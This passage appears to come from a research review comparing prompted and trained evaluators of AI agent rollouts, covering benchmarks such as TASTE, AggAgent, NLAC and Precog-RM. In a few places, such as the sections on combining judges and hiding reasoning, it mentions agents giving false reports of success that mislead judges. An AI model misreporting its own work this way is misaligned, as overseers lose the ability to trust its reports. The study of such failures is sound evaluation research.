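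Judges of rollouts may offer the same opportunity. Wang and colleagues found that, among the rollouts nearly every method got wrong, one model's mistakes were mostly successes it rejected and another's were mostly failures it accepted. Averaging the judgments of a strict judge and a lenient one could bring the estimated success rate closer to the truth. But Talebirad and colleagues tested guesses about photographs, which are much simpler than rollouts. Averaging also won't correct the error when both judges trust an agent's false report.

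### When single judgements are close to chance

Combining judgements works only if each one contains some information. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this on picking the better of two proposals for AI safety research, a task without a checkable answer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart and was strongly confident about. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time.

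The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference on 60% of pairs. The other models scored from about 41% upwards, each with a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way, and none was clearly different from chance. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the best models on general agent tests.

If nine judges were each right 60% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right 73% of the time, close to the researchers' 77%. If their errors were as correlated as those measured on other tasks, the gain would be much smaller. If each judge were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right 27% of the time even with independent errors, because voting also amplifies a tendency to be wrong.

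Some of the errors in *TASTE* seem to be of this kind. In 18 of the 92 pairs, both proposals answered the same research question. Fable 5 got 69% of the other 74 pairs right, which implies that it got only about four of these 18 right, when guessing would get about nine. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question, but the models often did so anyway. Baig and colleagues found this reason behind 42% of the predictions on such pairs, compared with 5% on the others. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 points, so changing the prompt could remove part of a bias that more votes with the old prompt would leave in place.

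Another error depended on the order of the proposals. Swapping them changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders throughout, but the models most affected by order still tended to be less accurate.

*TASTE* also compares separate and joint judging. Fable 5 ranked the right proposal first 58% of the time when it scored each proposal in its own prompt and 60% of the time when it read both together, which is no measurable difference with 92 pairs. In the LunarLander test, much of the advantage of comparison seemed to come from avoiding ties. In *TASTE*, the models gave scores to two decimal places, so ties were unlikely. The similar results support the idea that a finer scale can recover some of what separate judging loses, though a judge this close to chance may have had little to gain from comparison anyway.

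Adding examples of researchers' preferences to the scoring instructions didn't reliably help either. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 48% to 54% but lowered Opus 5 from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations suggest they picked up crude rules from the examples, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the test was too quick. They estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web. Fable 5 did do better with more reasoning, scoring 48% at its lowest setting and 60% at its highest. But it was the only model that improved with more reasoning both when comparing proposals and when scoring them separately.

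### Giving the aggregator tools

Separate judging and joint reading can also be combined. In AggAgent, the system that Lee and colleagues built for search and research agents, the rollouts stay outside the prompt. The aggregator begins with only the task and some basic facts about each rollout, such as its length and the tools it used. It then works from the general to the specific:

1. It retrieves all the final answers and notes where they agree or conflict.
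2. It searches individual rollouts for keywords related to the conflicts.
3. Where a search result isn't enough, it reads a range of steps in full.
4. It writes a final answer and gives its reasons.

The aggregator can therefore compare rollouts that would never fit in one prompt together, and it can check an agent's claim against what a website actually returned. Lee and colleagues compared it with methods that use only computation. On the 150 BrowseComp questions, with eight rollouts for each, the share of correct answers was:

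| Agent and aggregator | Average rollout | Majority vote | Highest stated confidence | AggAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 27.4% | 32.7% | 51.3% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 40.3% | 47.3% | 58.7% | 62.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.2% | 60.7% | 70.7% | 71.3% |

Majority voting did poorly because the right answer is often in the minority. GLM-4.7-Flash found it in at least one of eight rollouts on 59% of questions, but in only 27% of all rollouts. Picking the answer from the rollout where the agent reported the highest confidence did much better, and with MiniMax-M2.5 it came within one question of AggAgent. So an agent's reported confidence can help choose between rollouts, even though it is a poor guide to whether a particular rollout succeeded.

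This shortcut didn't work for long answers. On the medical questions in HealthBench-Hard, MiniMax-M2.5's most confident answers scored 8.8, slightly below its average of 9.7, while AggAgent scored 24.5. Lee and colleagues attribute the shortcut's low score to poorly calibrated confidence. Majority voting isn't possible for long answers.

AggAgent added only 5.7% to the cost of running the eight rollouts, compared with 41% for summarising each rollout and combining the summaries, which requires a model to read every rollout in full. Combining only the final answers added 3.7%. Using a stronger model as the aggregator generally improved the results further, so it may make sense to spend more on the aggregator than on the agents.

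A variant that picks the best rollout instead of writing a new answer is closer to evaluation. It was competitive with the full system on search questions, where a rollout is usually clearly right or wrong. It did far worse on open-ended research, because each rollout contained different good parts. When MiniMax-M2.5 aggregated eight rollouts per question from GLM-4.7-Flash, the full system answered more BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly than perfect selection among those rollouts would have.

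For evaluators, the most useful experiment may be the one that hid the agents' private reasoning from the aggregator. This lowered average scores by 2.8 points with GLM-4.7-Flash, 1.3 with Qwen3.5-122B and almost nothing with MiniMax-M2.5. Wang and colleagues found that seeing the agent's reasoning improved a GPT-5-mini judge by only about 1.6 points. False claims in the reasoning misled the judge in *AgentRewardBench*, so hiding the reasoning could prevent some errors with little loss of performance. However, the agent's final message to the user may contain the same false claims, and the judge usually needs to read that message.

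### Splitting the input and calculating in code

AggAgent searches its rollouts selectively, so it could easily miss an event that a count has to include. Other systems are better suited to covering everything. Pham and colleagues compared several such systems, which they call harnesses, meaning the software around a model that controls what it reads and which tools it can use:

- In a recursive language model (RLM), the long input sits outside the prompt. The main model cuts it into pieces, sends these to further model calls and combines the answers.
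- OpenCode and mini-swe-agent are coding agents. They keep the input in files, which they can search or process with scripts.
- The ReAct harness lets the model search for passages by meaning and read selected documents.

Besides Oolong, the tests included four new tasks of a similar length. In one of them, 15 out of 700 memos contradict something that other memos jointly imply. In another, the model has to find the five pairs among 200 programs that always produce the same output, while many near-copies behave differently. An answer counts only if the whole set is right. These are GPT-5.6-sol's accuracy and average cost per question:

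| Harness | Oolong (counting) | Contradictory memos | Matching programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reads everything in one prompt) | 64% ($0.69) | 44% ($1.17) | 44% ($0.78) |
| RLM | 78% ($3.70) | 92% ($7.23) | 2% ($7.86) |
| OpenCode | 74% ($2.08) | 10% ($3.11) | 0% ($5.41) |
| mini-swe-agent | 86% ($0.22) | 100% ($0.58) | 42% ($1.34) |
| ReAct | 70% ($0.75) | 6% ($2.77) | 52% ($2.68) |

Every harness did better than direct reading on Oolong. Pham and colleagues point out that Oolong can be solved by classifying each item independently and adding up the results, which is the same as judging rollouts separately. Mini-swe-agent was the most accurate and cost less than a third as much as direct reading.

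On the memos, the model in mini-swe-agent read the text and collected the facts into a table, then ran a script that combined them and checked every claim. OpenCode had similar tools but often reread the memos or used more model calls to check overlapping sets of them, and it scored 10%. Access to code therefore doesn't help much unless the model uses it to combine the facts and check the claims.

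Splitting the work failed at matching programs. The RLM scored 2% and cost ten times as much as direct reading, which scored 44%. It used its extra calls to work out what each program was for and to group similar ones, but the near-copies within a group all seem to do the same thing, so too many candidates were left for the final comparison. The ReAct harness did better because its search found likely matches to compare directly.

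Using a harness can lower a strong model's score. Averaged over the four new tasks, GPT-5.6-sol scored 60% without a harness and 68% with mini-swe-agent, but only 41% to 54% with the other three harnesses. Weaker models had more to gain. For example, Qwen3.8-27B went from 0% to 38.5% with OpenCode.

Measuring how often the customer-service agent fails resembles Oolong. A judge can read each rollout once and record whether the database ended up correct, how many times the agent modified the order, and whether it asked the customer first. A script can then count the results, whether there are eight rollouts or 800. Working out why some attempts fail is more like matching the programs, because the important difference may be one that nobody thought to have the judge record.

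An evaluator could therefore do both in turn. A model would first read a few successes and failures together and suggest differences that might matter, such as modifying the order too early. Each suggestion would become a column in the table, and the judge would check each rollout separately for these differences. The script could then report how often each difference occurred among successes and among failures, which would reveal explanations that fitted the first few rollouts only by coincidence. These figures would not reveal a mistake that the judge made in every row, so people would still need to check a sample of rows against the rollouts.

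## How does an untrained evaluator compare with a trained one?

Anyone who has many rollouts with known outcomes can use them to train an evaluator instead of prompting one. Most of the evidence on whether this is worthwhile is about critics rather than judges, and some of it is about the method behind the claim that language models can aggregate futures without training.

### Predicted futures instead of real rollouts

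That method, Natural Language Actor-Critic (NLAC), evaluates an action by predicting what will happen next. As Hong and colleagues define it, it works like this:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. A trained model, the language successor model, reads the situation and the action and writes a few sentences about how the rollout will continue and end. Sampling from it $k$ times gives $k$ possible futures.
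3. The language evaluator, a prompted model, combines the $k$ descriptions into a critique of the action.
4. The agent reads the critique and revises the action.
5. Training makes the agent more likely to choose the revised action straight away.

The successor model learns through a natural-language version of temporal-difference learning. Each training example records one step, with a situation, an action and the response. A more slowly updated copy of the model predicts the future from the new situation, and a prompt merges this prediction with the response. The model then trains to write the merged description from the original situation and action alone.

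Hong and colleagues see the main weakness of NLRL, the method of Feng and colleagues, as its aggregator's need to read fresh rollouts from the current agent. Long rollouts make for long prompts, and complex environments need more rollouts. Evaluating every action in a 20-step rollout with eight fresh rollouts each takes 160 additional rollouts, and comparing four candidate actions at each step takes 640. These rollouts are out of date once the agent changes. NLAC avoids this problem because it can learn from single steps that an earlier version of the agent took.

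The objection applies mainly to starting new rollouts from every situation. It is weaker if the prompt contains rollouts that training produces anyway, such as the other rollouts in a GRPO group.

Hong and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, their critiques rank actions in the same order as the true values. One assumption is that merging descriptions in words corresponds to adding and averaging the model's internal representations of them. The proof can't replace an experiment on aggregation, because this assumption is close to what the experiment would have to show.

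### How much of the outcome does the critic predict?

Explained variance measures how much of the variation in returns a critic's estimates account for. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, define it as

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(R - \hat{V})}{\text{Var}(R)}$$

where $R$ is the return and $\hat{V}$ is the critic's estimate. Perfect prediction gives 1. A critic that always gives the same estimate gets 0, and one whose estimates add noise can score below 0.

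Even a perfect critic usually can't reach an explained variance of 1, because part of the outcome is luck. For example, the customer-service agent asks about other changes first in half its attempts, and it succeeds 80% of the time when it does and 45% when it doesn't. A critic that knows these rates but sees only the first action has an explained variance of 0.13. Adding a constant such as 0.3 to every estimate also doesn't change the explained variance, so a high score doesn't mean that the estimates are calibrated.

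Hong and colleagues tested critics on 100 held-out rollouts from τ-bench:

| Critic | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Written critiques, untrained | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Written critiques, trained | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Numerical estimates, trained | 0.41 | 0.28 |

Training nearly doubled the explained variance of the written critiques. The agents trained only on retail jobs, so the airline result suggests the benefit carries over to a related task. But with 100 rollouts, each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.07, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

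The numerical critic predicted retail outcomes best. It has an advantage here because it is trained to output a number, while a critique has to be converted into one. But its lead still means that writing the evaluation in words didn't make it more accurate, though the words add advice on how to change the action.

This advice may help the agent more than accurate prediction does. When Hong and colleagues trained agents to follow a numerical critic directly, the agents succeeded on only 18% of retail jobs with a 7-billion-parameter model and 31% with a 32-billion-parameter one, the lowest rates of any training method they tried.

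### What the agents gained

The agent results allow a fairly close comparison between trained and untrained evaluation. NLRL's untrained aggregator combines up to eight real transitions (single steps) with predictions of their future value. An ablation called NLQL uses the trained critic instead, but, like NLRL, chooses among sampled actions. The full method revises the action with the help of the critique. These are the success rates on retail jobs:

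| Method | Evaluation | How the agent improves its action | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLRL | Untrained, up to eight real transitions | Chooses among samples | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| NLQL | Trained critic | Chooses among samples | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| NLAC | Trained critic | Revises after the critique | 0.42 | 0.59 |

Replacing the untrained aggregator with the trained critic gained 4 points with the 7B model and 7 with the 32B model. On 500 test jobs, a single success rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the 4-point gain could be chance. Having the agent revise its action added another 13 and 8 points, respectively. So most of NLAC's lead over NLRL with the 7B model, and about half with the 32B model, comes from how the agent uses the evaluation.

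An earlier version of the paper reports that NLRL's evaluations on these tasks were almost always positive. Such evaluations give the agent little basis for choosing one action over another. Hong and colleagues suggest that NLRL had too few samples in the prompt to model the environment, and that instruction-tuned models tend to be positive anyway.

None of this tests NLAC's own aggregator, because the evaluator received only one predicted future ($k = 1$). The appendix doesn't test a larger $k$ either, although an earlier version says that environments with more randomness may need it.

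In principle, a larger $k$ could matter a lot. Suppose the predictor of futures is perfect and the evaluator simply reports the share of futures that end in success. If a share $q$ of the variance in returns depends on the situation and the rest is luck, the explained variance is

$$q - \frac{1-q}{k}$$

With $q = 0.5$, this is 0 for one future, 0.25 for two and 0.44 for eight. A single sampled future depends on luck as much as the real outcome does, and averaging over more futures reduces that luck. A critique can avoid some of it by describing what typically happens, but then the successor model does the aggregation.

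The evaluator in these experiments wasn't strictly untrained. One model plays every role with different prompts, so training the successor model also changes the evaluator. Because there was only one future, Hong and colleagues also merged prediction and evaluation into a single answer and trained the model on all of it, including the verdict on whether the action was optimal. Their claim that only the prediction of futures needs training therefore remains untested.

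Sharing one model also caused problems. As training went on, the model got worse at following prompts for roles it wasn't directly trained in, such as merging descriptions and revising actions. With enough training, the agent's score fell to 0 in every run, so Hong and colleagues stopped training before the decline became noticeable. A penalty for drifting from the original model prevented the collapse, but the longer training it allowed didn't help much. A separate evaluator with frozen weights should avoid this kind of forgetting.

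### A critic trained to read scored rollouts

A trained critic can also read real rollouts in its prompt. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) trains one to do this on maths problems. It uses a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and generates 32 rollouts per problem, each scored 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The critic reads other rollouts of the same problem with their scores, then estimates the probability of success after every token of the rollout it is evaluating.

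At the start of a solution, the average score of the other rollouts is already a good estimate. Later, the critic can compare the partial solution with attempts that succeeded or failed. If the partial solution matches an approach that failed three times, the estimate should fall.

To measure the error, Manvi and colleagues chose nine points in each of 16 rollouts and generated eight fresh continuations from each point. The mean squared differences between the critic's estimate and the share of successful continuations were:

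| Critic | First third of rollout | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without other rollouts | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Trained with other rollouts | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Reading the other rollouts cut the error by more than half throughout. But the ordinary critic is a weak baseline in the middle of a rollout, where its squared error was above 0.25. An evaluator that ignored its input and always answered 0.5 would never exceed that. The test also covers only 16 rollouts, and eight continuations give a noisy measure of the true value.

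The critic's prediction loss (binary cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily) fell steadily as the number $k$ of rollouts in the prompt grew:

$$\text{loss} \propto k^{-0.16}$$

Doubling the number of rollouts lowers the loss by about 10%, and going from 1 to 32 lowers it by about 43%. Doubling reduces the standard error of a plain mean by 29%, but the two measures aren't equivalent because some prediction loss is unavoidable. The trend is still encouraging because it shows that a model can learn to benefit from 32 rollouts in one prompt, whereas Feng and colleagues found no steady trend with an untrained aggregator in mazes.

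A critic that had the correct answer in its prompt, but no other rollouts, learned more slowly than one that had them and ended with a higher loss. The answer lets a critic recognise a correct solution, but it doesn't show how often the model being evaluated makes a mistake or recovers from one.

Manvi and colleagues compared only trained critics, so their results don't show whether a model could use the same 32 rollouts through prompting alone. They also omit a simple baseline, the average score of the other rollouts, which Venkatraman and colleagues describe as a training-free value function. This baseline would probably account for some of the improvement in the first third.

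Venkatraman and colleagues provide some independent support for the idea. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the inputs and outputs of programs. The model did best with a critic that read the other three rollouts and their scores, and did slightly worse with an ordinary critic than with the group mean.

### Keeping the outcome out of the prompt

A critic's prompt must not reveal the outcome it has to predict. If the prompt reveals that a rollout failed, the critic can predict 0 from the first token. Its loss will be perfect, but its estimates won't show where the rollout went wrong.

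Manvi and colleagues express this as an independence condition on the extra information $\mathcal{I}$ in the prompt:

$$\mathcal{I} \perp a_t \mid s_t$$

Given the situation $s_t$, the extra information must be independent of the action $a_t$ that the agent took in this rollout. Other rollouts started independently from the same problem meet this condition, but the rest of the rollout under evaluation and its score don't.

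In the simplest form of training with a critic, each action gets the advantage $R - V$, where the critic's estimate $V$ serves as a baseline for the return $R$. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average direction of training, provided that the baseline doesn't depend on the action. If the critic is given the score, then $V = R$, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing.

An experiment confirmed this. Manvi and colleagues gave one critic the complete rollout and its score. Its training loss fell to 0, but its estimates had no correlation with those of the critic that reads other rollouts. A critic with no extra information reached a correlation of 0.57, and one with the correct answer reached 0.70. (These figures measure agreement with their own method, not with the true values.)

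In a group of eight rollouts with five successes, the condition means computing each rollout's baseline from the other seven. A success then has a baseline of 4/7 and an advantage of 0.43. GRPO violates the condition by averaging all eight returns, which gives an advantage of 0.375 before the division by the standard deviation. Venkatraman and colleagues show that this is harmless because it multiplies every advantage in the group by the same factor, here 7/8. They also state that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, whereas Manvi and colleagues call it necessary.

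The same precaution applies to a prompted critic, but not to a judge. Anyone who tests a critic on a group of rollouts has to remove the ending and score of the rollout it is evaluating, or the critic will look far more accurate than it is.

### Learning from the critic's estimates

More accurate estimates led to much better results in reinforcement learning, but only when training relied on them heavily. In PPO, the parameter $\lambda$ controls how much training relies on the critic's estimates. With $\lambda$ near 1, the final outcome determines most of the credit for each token, and the critic mainly supplies a baseline. With $\lambda = 0$, a token gets credit only for the change it causes in the critic's estimate.

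Manvi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,024 new rollouts with each method. These are the percentages of problems solved on three sets of maths problems:

| Method | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.5 | 45.6 | 72.4 |
| GRPO | 19.0 | 58.1 | 79.6 |
| PPO, ordinary critic, $\lambda = 0.99$ | 17.3 | 55.1 | 78.9 |
| PPO, critic with other rollouts, $\lambda = 0.99$ | 16.6 | 57.4 | 79.8 |
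| PPO, ordinary critic, $\lambda = 0$ | 11.5 | 47.8 | 71.5 |
| PPO, critic with other rollouts, $\lambda = 0$ | 29.3 | 70.3 | 84.7 |

With $\lambda = 0.99$, the two critics were about equally useful. With $\lambda = 0$, the ordinary critic was nearly useless, while the critic that read other rollouts beat GRPO by 5 to 12 points. This is strong evidence that the second critic's token-by-token estimates are informative, since the agent had little else to learn from.

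But GRPO had less data. It used only the 1,024 new rollouts, while the critic had already trained on a large collection of scored ones. Extra data alone doesn't explain the result, because the model reached only 13.0% on AIME after fine-tuning on all the successful rollouts in that collection. The experiment covers only one small model, right-or-wrong maths problems and a fixed critic. Manvi and colleagues leave larger models and repeated rounds of training to future work.

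### Prompted and trained models on the same task

The most direct comparison of prompted and trained critics is also in maths. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, had critics read a partial solution by an 8-billion-parameter model and rate its chance of success from 0 to 10. The prompt included the model's size and its average success rate. The researchers estimated the true chance by completing each partial solution several times, and measured the mean squared error:

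| Critic | Error |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, prompted | 0.299 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.129 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, after imitating GPT-5's reasoning | 0.137 |
| The same model, after further training on real outcomes | 0.051 |

The trained 8B model had less than half the error of GPT-5. Imitating GPT-5 only brought it to about GPT-5's level, and the rest of the improvement came from training on outcomes. The untrained 8B model did worse than always answering 0.5, perhaps partly because it had no instruction tuning.

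Shan and colleagues think GPT-5 did poorly because value depends on the policy. GPT-5 may identify a mistake in a solution without being able to predict how often this particular model would correct it. Even a little information about the model helped: GPT-5's error was 0.129 with the model's size and average success rate, and 0.164 without them. Scored rollouts of the same problem would give GPT-5 much more information about the model, but the experiment didn't include any. GPT-5 is also no longer among the strongest models, so the gap may be smaller now.

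Better estimates brought only a modest gain in this case. Averaged over six benchmarks, the agent trained with the critic solved 51.9% of problems, compared with 50.2% for GRPO. Even the trained critic often failed to identify the best next step. It gave the best of eight candidates its highest score 33% of the time, compared with 20% for an ordinary numerical critic and 12.5% for guessing.

For judges of finished rollouts, *SWE-Critix* (2026) reports an even larger effect of training. The untrained Qwen3 model accepted nearly all of the over 43,000 long coding-agent rollouts in the test set, so it recognised almost none of the failures. After supervised training and reinforcement learning, it recognised 64% of them. The untrained judge would have estimated a success rate of nearly 100% for any agent. But the model also had trouble following the instructions, so a stronger one might need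 less training.

An untrained evaluator can still be useful for choosing between rollouts. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) uses one to compare rollouts in pairs on three criteria, with a 20-level scale and eight repeated evaluations, and submits the winner. On four benchmarks covering coding, robotics and medicine, this did better than a single rollout and achieved much of the gain possible with perfect selection. An overly generous judge can still rank rollouts correctly if its scale is fine enough, so this result doesn't conflict with *SWE-Critix*.

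### A small predictor with a few labelled rollouts

A trained evaluator doesn't have to be a large language model. Precog-RM, from Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, predicts whether an agent's rollout will succeed by comparing it with labelled rollouts of the same task:

1. A standard text encoder turns each action and each response into a list of numbers.
2. A small trained network with two layers combines these into one list for the whole rollout.
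3. A program averages the lists of the labelled successes, and separately those of the labelled failures.
4. The new rollout gets a probability of success according to which average it is closer to.

The method therefore aggregates labelled examples by arithmetic, but keeps more information about each rollout than its return.

Gill and colleagues measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a random success gets a higher score than a random failure (0.5 is guessing). On τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench, the trained network Precog-RM scored 0.93 to 0.95 with about 33 labelled rollouts per task. Simple classifiers fitted to the same rollouts scored 0.92 to 0.93, so the trained network added little with that many examples. With only two successes and two failures, however, it was at least as accurate as the best simple classifier given eight of each.

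All of these figures come from tasks on which the agent sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. The main comparison is with fitted classifiers and includes no prompted judge, so it doesn't show how well a language model would do with the same four examples.

One test compares the network with an untrained copy that has random weights. Training on customer-service rollouts raised AUROC on new tasks of the same kind from 0.83 to 0.91, but lowered it on two other benchmarks from 0.74 to 0.69. A trained evaluator can therefore be worse than an untrained one outside its domain. The trained network transferred much better between agents. When trained on two models' rollouts, it scored 0.84 on average on a third model's, close to its usual 0.86.

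The labelled rollouts didn't help as much in AgentClinic, a test of medical diagnosis, where scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.87. An agent can often get the diagnosis right from what it already knows, so its questions and test results are less informative about the outcome. Gill and colleagues removed many such cases, but the remaining ones were still difficult.

### Costs and data

Training moves much of the cost to the start. A prompted aggregator needs no training data, but a model has to read the rollouts for each evaluation. The trained evaluators above need a large supply of scored rollouts or recorded steps before they are useful:

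| Evaluator | Training data | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Precog-RM on τ²-Bench | About 11,000 scored rollouts, plus a few for each new task | A small network and text embeddings |
| Critic of Manvi and colleagues | 32 scored rollouts per maths problem | Long prompts that need a lot of memory |
| Critic of Shan and colleagues | Partial solutions and their outcomes | 2.1 times standard PPO per round |
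| NLAC | 2,500 retail scenarios | 64 GPUs for up to 48 hours per benchmark |

NLAC used at most 3,072 GPU-hours, but that includes training the agent, so the critic accounts for only part of the total. By contrast, the whole learning process in Training-Free GRPO cost about $18, though it produced written lessons rather than value estimates.

A trained evaluator can also reduce the computation needed to train an agent. Gill and colleagues used Precog-RM during GRPO training to stop rollouts early and assign them the predicted outcome. A conservative setting cut computation by 10% with no loss in the agent's success rate (35.6%, compared with 35.0% for ordinary GRPO). A more aggressive setting cut it by 47%, but the success rate fell to 31.9%. Since the agent started at 20.8%, this setting still achieved 78% of ordinary GRPO's improvement.

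A trained critic may need repeated training, because its estimates apply to a particular policy. Shan and colleagues keep updating their critic as the agent learns. A prompted evaluator only needs the old rollouts in its prompt replaced with new ones.

Trained critics can do worse than an average, too. In Sudoku, the agent that Venkatraman and colleagues trained with an ordinary critic did worse than one trained with the group mean. Their solution, TETHER, mixes the two baselines:

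$$b = (1-\rho)\,\bar{R}_{\text{others}} + \rho\,V$$

Here $\bar{R}_{\text{others}}$ is the mean return of the other rollouts in the group, and $V$ is the critic's estimate. The weight $\rho$ starts at 0, and after each batch a program adjusts it towards the value that would have best predicted the returns. This method beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks, but it did worse than the mean alone on Sudoku.

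Nobody seems to have applied this to a prompted evaluator, but the calculation would be the same. A weight that stayed near 0 would mean that reading the rollouts added no information beyond their average return.
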